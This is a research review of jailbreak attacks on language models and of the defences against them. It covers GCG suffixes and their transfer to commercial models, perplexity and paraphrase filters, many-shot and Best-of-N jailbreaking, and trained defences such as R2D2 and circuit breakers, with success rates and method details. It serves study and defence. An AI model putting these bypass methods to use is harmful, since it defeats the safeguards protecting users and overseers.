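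The researchers then optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new requests against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2, even though Meta had trained Llama 2 on adversarial prompts that people had written. Zou and colleagues suspected that alignment training had mainly prepared models for the kinds of tricks a person would try.

### Transfer to commercial models

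GCG needs a model's gradients, which companies do not give to users. But a suffix made on open models might still work on others, just as pictures altered to fool one model often fool others. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using Vicuna together with two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They tested these suffixes on commercial models with 388 requests.

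| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request with an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
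| At least one of these attempts works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The often-quoted high figures are in the last row, where the attacker gets up to four attempts at each request. PaLM 2's 66% uses an even looser standard, because the researchers sampled eight answers each time and counted a success if any of them complied. Elsewhere, the same version of the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining why these differ from the figures in the table.

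One of the researchers raised the success rate further by rewording the readable part of the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5. This took up to 30 seconds per request, and GPT-3.5 then complied with nearly all of them.

Zou and colleagues offered a likely explanation for the high rate on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a network and a copy trained on its outputs. If so, Claude 2's rate of 2% might mean only that nobody had attacked a close enough copy of it. The researchers suggested testing this with open models trained on answers from Claude or GPT-4.

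Ancestry cannot be the whole explanation. When Zou and colleagues added Guanaco to the models used in the search, the attack's success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude Instant but fell slightly on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to process the long input correctly and returned a request for clarification. The researchers also noticed an apparent input filter in Claude's chat interface, though not in the API. They set Claude's randomness to zero for the tests, which suggests that they used the API, so the filter probably explains little of Claude 2's low rate.

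The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing and expected the exact strings they had found to stop working. But blocking individual strings could not solve the problem, because the program could produce practically unlimited new ones. On their web page, the researchers doubted that companies could ever fully patch the weakness, because similar attacks on image classifiers had persisted for ten years.

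### Filters, paraphrasing and what they cost

Gibberish is easy to recognise, and the earliest proposed defences relied on this. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried several simple ones that September. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of *n* tokens, it computes

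$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold. A stricter version does this for each stretch of ten tokens, so a long normal passage cannot hide a short burst of gibberish. The researchers set the threshold at the highest value for any plain AdvBench request.

The filters caught almost every GCG suffix. The simple version also blocked an average of 6% of harmless prompts, and the stricter one blocked 9%, which Jain and colleagues considered unacceptable for a filter used alone. They suggested that a company could send suspicious prompts to further checks instead of rejecting them. Every plain AdvBench request passed because the filters were designed to detect odd text, not harmful content. A fluent handmade jailbreak could pass for the same reason.

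An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that works as a jailbreak and also has low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this adaptive attack by adding perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises. When they gave perplexity enough weight for the suffixes to pass the simple filter almost every time, only about a fifth passed the stricter one, and more weight made the suffixes useless as jailbreaks. The attack improved when they shortened the suffixes to ten tokens, which jailbroke the models 52% of the time with the filter off and passed the stricter filter 32% of the time. Jain and colleagues counted this as a success for the defence, and it was a much better result than similar filters had achieved for images. But a filter that lets about a third of suffixes through would not stop an attacker who can try many of them for long.

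Another defence had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the model saw it, which usually removed the suffix. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, about the same as without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by 10% to 15%. Sometimes GPT-3.5 answered a prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The researchers also showed that an attacker with access to the paraphrasing model's weights could defeat the defence. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, they used GCG to find an input that made it return ten chosen adversarial tokens intact.

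A milder method split words into smaller tokens than usual to disrupt the exact token combinations a suffix depends on. On Vicuna, this lowered the attack's success rate only from 79% to 52%, and it made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests that had no suffix. The models had apparently learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens and did so less reliably when the same words were split differently.

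In 2023, adversarial training against GCG seemed to require too much compute. Jain and colleagues estimated that Zou's attack used 513,000 model evaluations, split between two models. Making a single string could take hours on several graphics processors, whereas adversarial training for images typically needs fewer than ten gradient steps per example. To use less compute, they fine-tuned a small LLaMA model on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful prompts that people had written, each paired with a refusal. GCG suffixes still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. This was a weak test of refusal training, however, because the model still complied with at least 89% of the harmful prompts when they had no suffix. When the researchers also trained it away from harmful answers, it began repeating the same token. Later researchers found ways to train on suffixes with less compute.

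Jain and colleagues left open whether text would remain harder to attack than images or whether better search methods would close the gap. The 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* also reported that gradient-based attacks had trouble with these defences as of late 2023. It cited the developer Simon Willison's objection that adding such layers only creates practical obstacles, which an attacker with enough resources should be able to overcome.

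### One request can be enough

Huang, Shah and colleagues found that a suffix made for one request can be universal. They reported this first in a 2024 workshop paper and then in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025). Researchers had generally believed that such a suffix would work only on its own request, and that a universal one required Zou's more compute-intensive search over many requests and models. Huang, Shah and colleagues used ordinary GCG to make one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried every suffix on all 50.

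On Llama 2, the suffixes worked 34% of the time on the requests they were made for, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On the newer Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Fewer than a tenth of the suffixes were this versatile, and choosing the best one after seeing its results somewhat overstates how well it works. But the average suffix also did better across all the requests than on the one it was made for. Zou's earlier results showed a hint of the same pattern. On Llama 2, one shared suffix had worked on 84% of new requests, while separate suffixes had worked on only 56%.

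Huang and colleagues concluded that GCG's search stops far from the best possible suffix for a request, and that luck plays a large part in the result. When they repeated the search from ten random starting points, the resulting suffixes differed considerably in how many requests they got the model to answer. Luck was not the only cause, because some requests consistently produced better suffixes than others. The researchers also suspected that GCG's loss was a poor measure of success. Either flaw could allow another suffix to do better on a request than the one GCG found for it. They suspected that the best suffixes worked by switching off refusal in general.

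The IRIS attack adds a term to the loss that suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal. With the same search as before, the success rate of suffixes on the requests they were optimized for rose from 2% to 58% on Llama 3. IRIS can also be combined with AutoDAN, a method that starts from a handwritten jailbreak and improves it automatically. A single suffix made this way on Llama 3 worked on 76% of 50 new requests to GPT-4o and on 48% of those to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. An attacker can therefore make a batch of suffixes on a small downloaded model, keep the best, and use them on a much larger commercial model with only one attempt per request.

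### How the suffixes fare against later models

The 2023 algorithm does much worse against newer commercial models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG suffixes succeeded on a single try 98% of the time against GPT-3.5, 13% against GPT-4o and 1.3% against Claude Sonnet 4. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that transferred suffixes succeeded 31% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, so these results are only indirect evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

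Prompt injection shows a similar drop. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised GCG suffixes on a small Qwen3 model and tried them on others. The suffixes still worked 24% to 30% of the time on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, so size alone gave it little protection. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference fits Zou's suggestion that transfer depends on how closely the models are related.

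Old suffixes are a static attack, though, so they are a weak test of a new model. GCG failed completely on GPT-5, but in the same tests a newer attack proposed in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* succeeded 19% of the time. Other researchers, and more recently AI agents, have also designed stronger searches.

Even with white-box access, the original algorithm can fail. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a 5% success rate for GCG on Llama 3, against 77% on the open model Mistral, and attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. That training may well have made Llama 3 harder to attack with GCG, but Huang and colleagues raised the success rate on the same model from 2% to 58% by changing the loss.

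## Many-shot jailbreaking and repeated sampling, 2024

GCG needs gradients to find a suffix, either from the target model or from an open model similar enough for the suffix to transfer. Two attacks published in 2024 don't need gradients. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends randomly altered versions of one request until the model answers. Many-shot jailbreaking works better with more examples, and Best-of-N with more attempts. Researchers found that both improve along fairly regular curves.

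### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if the prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each example a shot. In many-shot jailbreaking, each shot is an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers a harmful request, and the attacker's real request comes last.

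Researchers had tried this with a few examples in 2023. Five examples had practically no effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model of that year. Adding many more became possible when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, the post that announced the attack on 2 April 2024, windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay, and some held a million or more by the time of the post.

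Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported the full study in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They had a model without safety training write the compliant answers, shuffled the examples and sent everything as a single prompt. The basic attack works only through a developer's programming interface, because chat websites do not let users insert invented earlier turns. Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing. It published partly because the attack was so simple that somebody else would probably find it soon.

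### Results with up to 256 shots

The most relevant test used harmful requests in four categories. This is how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer:

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
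| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Claude 2.0 itself served as the judge, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples, and its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time. The success rate had not levelled off at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

Anil and colleagues also tested two easier behaviours. The first was answering yes-or-no questions the way a psychopath might, which Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all did nearly every time with about 128 shots. The second was insulting a user who had asked a harmless question. Claude 2.0 did this more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. These results show that the effect is general, but answering "yes" on a personality test does not give anyone dangerous help.

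Other members of the team repeated the experiment with their own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best black-box attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on the model succeeded 2% of the time. Wording the examples and requests in the style of other known attacks raised the many-shot rate to about 40%.

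An attacker who wants weapons instructions presumably has none to use as examples. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on other subjects would get a model to answer requests about deception. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. In most other categories, the mismatch weakened the attack, but adding more examples still improved it. The researchers suggested that a long and varied enough set of examples might serve as a universal jailbreak.

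### The power law

To see how the effect grows, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to harmful answers written in advance. The average followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ shots})\right]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side is the negative log-likelihood, or loss, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. On the right, *n* is the number of shots, *C* sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and *K* is the loss that remains however many shots the attacker adds. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with intercept log *C* and slope −α.

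The loss can show a change in the model long before any sample contains a harmful answer. But it can't be converted directly into an attack success rate, because it covers only one exact wording. A model may be very unlikely to produce that wording and still be likely to give another harmful answer.

The researchers also gave the base model behind Claude 2.0, which had not yet had chat training, increasing numbers of examples from six harmless question-answering and reasoning tests. Its loss on the correct answers followed power laws too. This is some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If it does, developers may struggle to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning.

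Anil and colleagues also showed how a power law could arise in a simplified network, though they did not test whether real models work this way. In the simplified network, one component averages a signal over all *n* examples and passes the average on. The average differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks like 1/√*n*. In the expected output, errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, and the remaining error shrinks like 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1.

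Larger models were often easier to attack. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the bigger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given loss. But for an older family with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers could fit two harmless benchmarks with the same exponent at every size.

### What refusal training changed

Anil and colleagues used the curve's two parameters, its intercept and exponent, to measure the effect of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and then of reinforcement learning. Both kinds of safety training raised the intercept, which made a harmful answer less likely at any given number of shots, but they did not reduce the exponent, so each additional example still helped the attacker about as much as before.

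A toy example with invented numbers shows why the exponent matters more. Suppose the loss is *C* times *n* to the power −0.5, with no floor, and the attack works once the loss falls to 1. The attacker then needs *C*² shots:

| Toy model | Shots needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 8, exponent 0.5 | 64 | 22,000 |
| *C* = 16, exponent 0.5 | 256 | 87,000 |
| *C* = 8, exponent 0.25 | 4,096 | 1.4 million |

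The token counts assume 340 tokens per shot, about the average in the 205-shot prompts. Doubling *C* quadruples the number of shots needed, but the longer prompt still fits easily in a large context window. Halving the exponent makes the prompt too long for a million-token window.

Doubling *C* multiplies the number of shots needed by 2 to the power 1/α. With an exponent of 0.1, that is a factor of about 1,000, so raising the intercept can make the attack much harder when the curve is already shallow. Anil and colleagues accepted that this might be enough for a product with a limited context window, but worried that other jailbreaks lower the intercept again. The attack became stronger at every length they tested when they added a known trick that pushes the model to begin by agreeing. GCG suffixes gave mixed results, perhaps because their effect depends on their position in the prompt.

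The researchers then tried adversarial training against this attack. They fine-tuned a model on prompts with 1 to 10 shots, some harmful and some harmless, always paired with a harmless final answer, and tested it with up to 30 shots. They also ran reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replacing the usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. In both cases the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. The floor *K* did not change much either. Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

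Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion from a different formula. They treated the model as if it were estimating which kind of text it is reading and revising that estimate with each example. In a simplified version with two possibilities, a compliant assistant and a refusing one, the odds after *n* examples are

$$\text{odds}_n=\text{odds}_0\times r^{\,n},$$

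where *r* is how much more likely each example is if the assistant is compliant. If training cuts the starting odds by a factor of 1,000 and each example doubles them, ten more examples are enough to undo the training.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. Their formula fitted real models about as well as the power law did, so the result doesn't prove that models reason the way the formula assumes. They suggested that developers may use too little computation on tuning compared with pretraining. In their experiments with tiny models, the larger ones needed more tuning to suppress an unwanted behaviour.

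### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Anil and colleagues had more success when they changed the prompt instead of the model. On 256 harmful questions with 205 shots each, the unprotected Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 61% of the time. Adding 20 examples of refusals before the prompt lowered this only to 54%. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The warning told the model that it might be facing a trick and was free to refuse.

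The warning was only a few sentences long, but its effect was large and held for shorter attacks too. However, the attack was static, and nobody tried to write examples that would make the model disregard the warning. The researchers also left for later work how much the warning would harm ordinary use. Anthropic reported that it had already introduced some mitigations and was watching for variations that might evade them.

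### A training experiment that flattened the slope

The finding about the exponent did not hold in every case. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples and found that the slope flattened substantially. Panickssery had also worked on the original study.

The training set mixed many-shot attacks, each ending in a refusal or a polite answer, with ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples. Half of the attacks used invented labels in place of the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from whatever a user types, which would force an attacker to invent substitutes.

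With the longest attacks tested, two AI judges rated 3–4% of the model's answers on the insult test appropriate before fine-tuning and 97–100% after. On three sets of harmful requests, the share rose from 54–79% to 96–99%. The training used none of the requests in two of those sets, so the model had not just memorised the subjects.

The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused harmless requests less often than the untuned model, learned a new task from examples just as well, and scored about the same on a standard conversation test. But in side-by-side comparisons of long ordinary chats, the judges preferred the untuned model's answers, by 53% to about 20%.

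The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Shots in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Shots in the test | up to 30 | up to 48 |
| Training data | up to 1.1 billion tokens (supervised) | about 4,000 examples |
| Invented labels in training | none reported | in half of the attacks |
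| Slope after training | about the same | flat or reversed on three test sets, still falling on one |

The amount of data cannot explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery worked within a context window of 8,192 tokens, so their 4,000 examples came to at most 33 million tokens, a small fraction of what Anil and colleagues used. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels, and report that the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set without them.

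The number of shots may also matter. Anil and colleagues tested their model on attacks up to three times as long as any in its training, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within or very close to the range they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery's result shows that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but it is weaker evidence about attacks with hundreds of shots. They projected that the jailbreak would return at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens, on the one set where the slope was still falling, and suggested that training on longer attacks might fix any such failure. Neither team changed one feature of the training at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. The unchanged exponent does at least look like a property of particular training sets rather than a general law of fine-tuning.

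### Best-of-N jailbreaking

A developer can limit many-shot attacks by shortening the context window, though this makes the model less useful. A shorter window does nothing against an attacker who sends many short prompts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) automated this kind of attack. A program makes random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, keeping it readable, and sends it to the model. If the model refuses, the program makes new random changes to the request and tries again, up to *N* tries. The attack needs only black-box access and doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose later changes.

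The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every answer the automatic judge flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave any relevant information, even if incomplete. With 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

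With only 100 tries per request, the attack already succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to GPT-4o, where the run cost about $9. Reasoning protected a little against the attack. In the LessWrong discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers reported a 69% success rate on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini after 3,000 tries, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o-mini. The attack also worked, usually less well, with requests put into altered images or sound recordings.

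Chat models normally choose each token partly at random, so even an unchanged request may eventually succeed. But with 500 tries, making random changes to the request raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times the rate researchers got by resending it unchanged. The attack also still worked when they set the model's own randomness to zero.

When Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had succeeded, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average. The researchers also found no clear relation between the kind of change made to a prompt and the content of the request. This is a problem for adversarial training, which relies on collecting failures that have something in common for the model to learn.

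*LIAR* (2024), which proposes a rival method, points out that a perplexity filter can easily catch the garbled prompts. That is a good defence against this version of the attack, but Hughes and colleagues noted that an attacker could use other variations, such as rewording the request. They also combined the attack with many-shot jailbreaking. A block of 100 shots alone worked on only 6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Putting the block in front of every altered request cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

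### Explaining the Best-of-N curve

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed another power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=a\,N^{-b}$$

Here *N* is the number of tries per request, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The researchers predicted the final success rates from only the first 1,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

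The power law is puzzling at first. If each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *N* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which falls exponentially with *N*, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that this chance does fall exponentially for each individual request.

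The power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. If one request has a 1% chance of success per try and another has a 0.01% chance, then after 100 tries the attacker has a 63% chance of success on the first and only 1% on the second. Reaching 63% on the second takes 10,000 tries. In a large test set, increasingly hard requests make the average success rate rise more slowly than the rate for any single request.

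Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* when the density of requests with a small success chance *p* is proportional to *p* to the power *b* − 1. Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than a power law, but this exception supports the explanation. The attack broke every request within the allowed number of tries, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the average down.

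Researchers still disagree about how difficulty is distributed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which leads to a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed exponent exists. His model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over an energy barrier. The chance that an altered request succeeds on one try is

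$$p=\min\left(1,\ e^{-A-h/T}\right).$$

*A* is a barrier whose height depends on the request, *h* is a second barrier whose height depends on the random alteration, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of *A* across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that governs how high *h* tends to be, and the correlation between *A* and that quantity.

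In this model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent grows as the attacker makes more tries. Biroli found that the exponent on Qwen2.5-3B rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after several hundred. A growing exponent would also be consistent with the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues that came out too low. When Biroli fitted his model on up to 100 alterations and predicted the results for 10,000, its error was less than half that of the Beta model on both language models he tested. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported that the power law eventually turns into exponential decay. Biroli attributes this to small test sets, where the single hardest request eventually determines the curve.

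His evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments added noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of changing its spelling. When people checked answers from Qwen2.5-3B that had been flagged as harmful, they agreed with only 14% of the flags from his main judge, compared with 79% of those from a stricter judge. Using the stricter judge's labels changed the fitted numbers but not the accuracy of the predictions. Even under those labels, 10,000 tries produced harmful answers to at least 357 of the 400 requests on each of the two instruction-tuned Qwen models.

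## Models trained to withstand attacks, and the stronger attacks that broke them

From early 2024, several research groups trained models specifically to withstand jailbreaks and reported attack success rates often below 10%. Other researchers then tested most of these models with adaptive attacks or human testers who had time to experiment. Success rates usually rose steeply, though not every defence failed completely.

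### R2D2: training on live suffix attacks

In 2023, adversarial training against suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) seemed to need too much compute. GCG took about 20 minutes to make a single suffix on a model with 7 billion parameters. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test set of the same name, reduced the compute needed with a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes attached and continues to improve those suffixes while the model trains, rather than starting each one from scratch.

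At each of 500 training updates, the program picks eight requests from the pool and runs five GCG steps on each suffix against the current model. It then trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The run took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, or 128 processor-hours. Making eight new suffixes for every update would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

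If *x* is a request with its current suffix, *t* the agreeing opening that GCG is trying to produce and *r* a fixed refusal, the training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\bigl(1-p(t\mid x)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(r\mid x).$$

The first loss makes the agreeing opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. This is adversarial training in the sense of Mądry's formula because the attack runs inside the training loop, where GCG does the inner search.

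GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. R2D2 also did better against every other attack than Zephyr, a comparable model without this training. But Mazeika and colleagues noted that the improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to reword the request in ordinary language, using each refusal to revise the next attempt. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 48% of the time, and TAP 61%.

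In April 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion adapted their attack to each model they tested (*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*). Their usual prompt worked on R2D2 for 8% of requests, and for 12% when a program also searched for a suffix to add. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts laid out as a request followed by a suffix. A prompt with a different layout, which included an example of a compliant answer, worked for 90% of requests, and adding a suffix search raised this to 100%. The same prompt was less effective on models such as Llama 2, so the weakness was partly specific to R2D2.

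The 5.9% and the 100% are not strictly comparable. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4 gave the answer the highest possible harmfulness score. But the different test cannot explain the increase, because R2D2 resisted their usual prompt on the same 50 requests with the same judge.

R2D2 held up against GCG, the attack it was trained on. When *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) retested it, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% against a refusal-trained model of the same size. But the protection lowered the quality of R2D2's responses. It scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a conversation test. Mazeika and colleagues gave a comparable model 6.5 and considered general performance preserved, but Zou and colleagues measured 7.6 for that model, which makes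 the loss look much larger.

### Latent adversarial training

A developer can attack the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, instead of searching for text that makes the model fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes latent adversarial training as the usual loop of finding failures and then training on them, but with the search done over activations instead of inputs.

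*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two functions. The first, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into activations, and the second, *g*, turns the activations into probabilities for the answer. Each training prompt comes with a harmless answer *y* and a harmful answer *ỹ*. In its simplest form, the method first looks for a small disturbance δ that makes the harmful answer likely, and then trains the model to give the harmless answer despite it:

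$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y_i\bigr),\qquad \min_{\theta}\sum_i L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\bigr).$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *L* is low when the model gives the stated answer a high probability, and ε limits the size of the disturbance. Activations vary continuously, so the search can use projected gradient descent, as on images, with ε in place of the small box around a photograph. Because the attacker no longer has to produce an actual prompt, the method resembles the "relaxed" adversarial training that Redwood's team proposed in 2022.

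However, a small disturbance of the activations may not correspond to any possible prompt, and a real jailbreak may change them by more than ε. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the method simulates too narrow a range of harmful answers, since real jailbreaks can also lead a model to give harmful help as role-play, hypothetical scenarios or code.

A low measured attack success rate is also hard to interpret. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's observation that nobody knows how to check whether a text model has become robust, because finding adversarial text is such a hard search problem. In August 2024, researchers avoided this problem by using human attackers to test latent adversarial training and another new defence, circuit breakers.

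### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou, who had led the work on GCG, and his colleagues thought that adversarial training fixed one weakness at a time. They proposed instead to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful answers, whatever the prompt. They call this technique circuit breaking, and their main version of it is representation rerouting.

The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful material, and the other contains ordinary conversations and examples that the model should go on handling as before. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text, and the training compares the activations of the two models. With *h*₀ for the original activations and *h* for the new ones, the loss is

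$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\max\bigl(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\bigr)+c_r\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2,$$

where *x*ₛ is a harmful text and *x*ᵣ one of the texts to preserve. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, until they have nothing in common with it. The second keeps all other activations where they were. The weight *c*ₛ halves over the course of training, while *c*ᵣ rises from zero to the same value.

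Some models, such as Llama 3, already refuse most harmful requests, so a harmful request would mainly produce the activations of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from the training examples and kept only the harmful answer. This taught the model to break down once an attacker had got past the refusal.

They tested the models on HarmBench requests under nine attacks and with no attack:

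| Model | Average attack success | Most successful attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal-trained | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 |
| R2D2 | 31.7% | 68.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 23.3% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal-trained | 38.1% | 91.2% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 |
| Cygnet (Llama 3 with circuit breakers and related methods) | 0.8% | 7.9% | 8.21 |

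None of these attacks were used in training, and the conversation scores barely changed. Both results were new for a model-level defence. However, the average includes the test without an attack and weights failed and successful attacks equally, whereas a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) published the first retest a month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They were suspicious of the low success rates that the original test had reported for embedding attacks: 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. In an embedding attack, the attacker directly alters the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, so the prompt no longer has to correspond to any text. In other fields, such attacks succeed every time if nothing limits the size of the change.

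A better optimiser and starting point raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Schwinn and Geisler then generated 20 answers per request during the attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, which raised both rates to 100%. They did no further tuning, and a manual check suggested that the judge had not inflated the result.

This disproved a specific claim, but it provided little evidence about attacks typed into a chat window, because only someone with the model's weights can alter its embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler, like Zou and colleagues before them, called the attack unrealistically strong for closed models. It also succeeded every time on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model. The result shows that circuit breakers did not remove a weakness that other models share, but it does not show how well they resist text attacks.

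### People with half an hour and several turns

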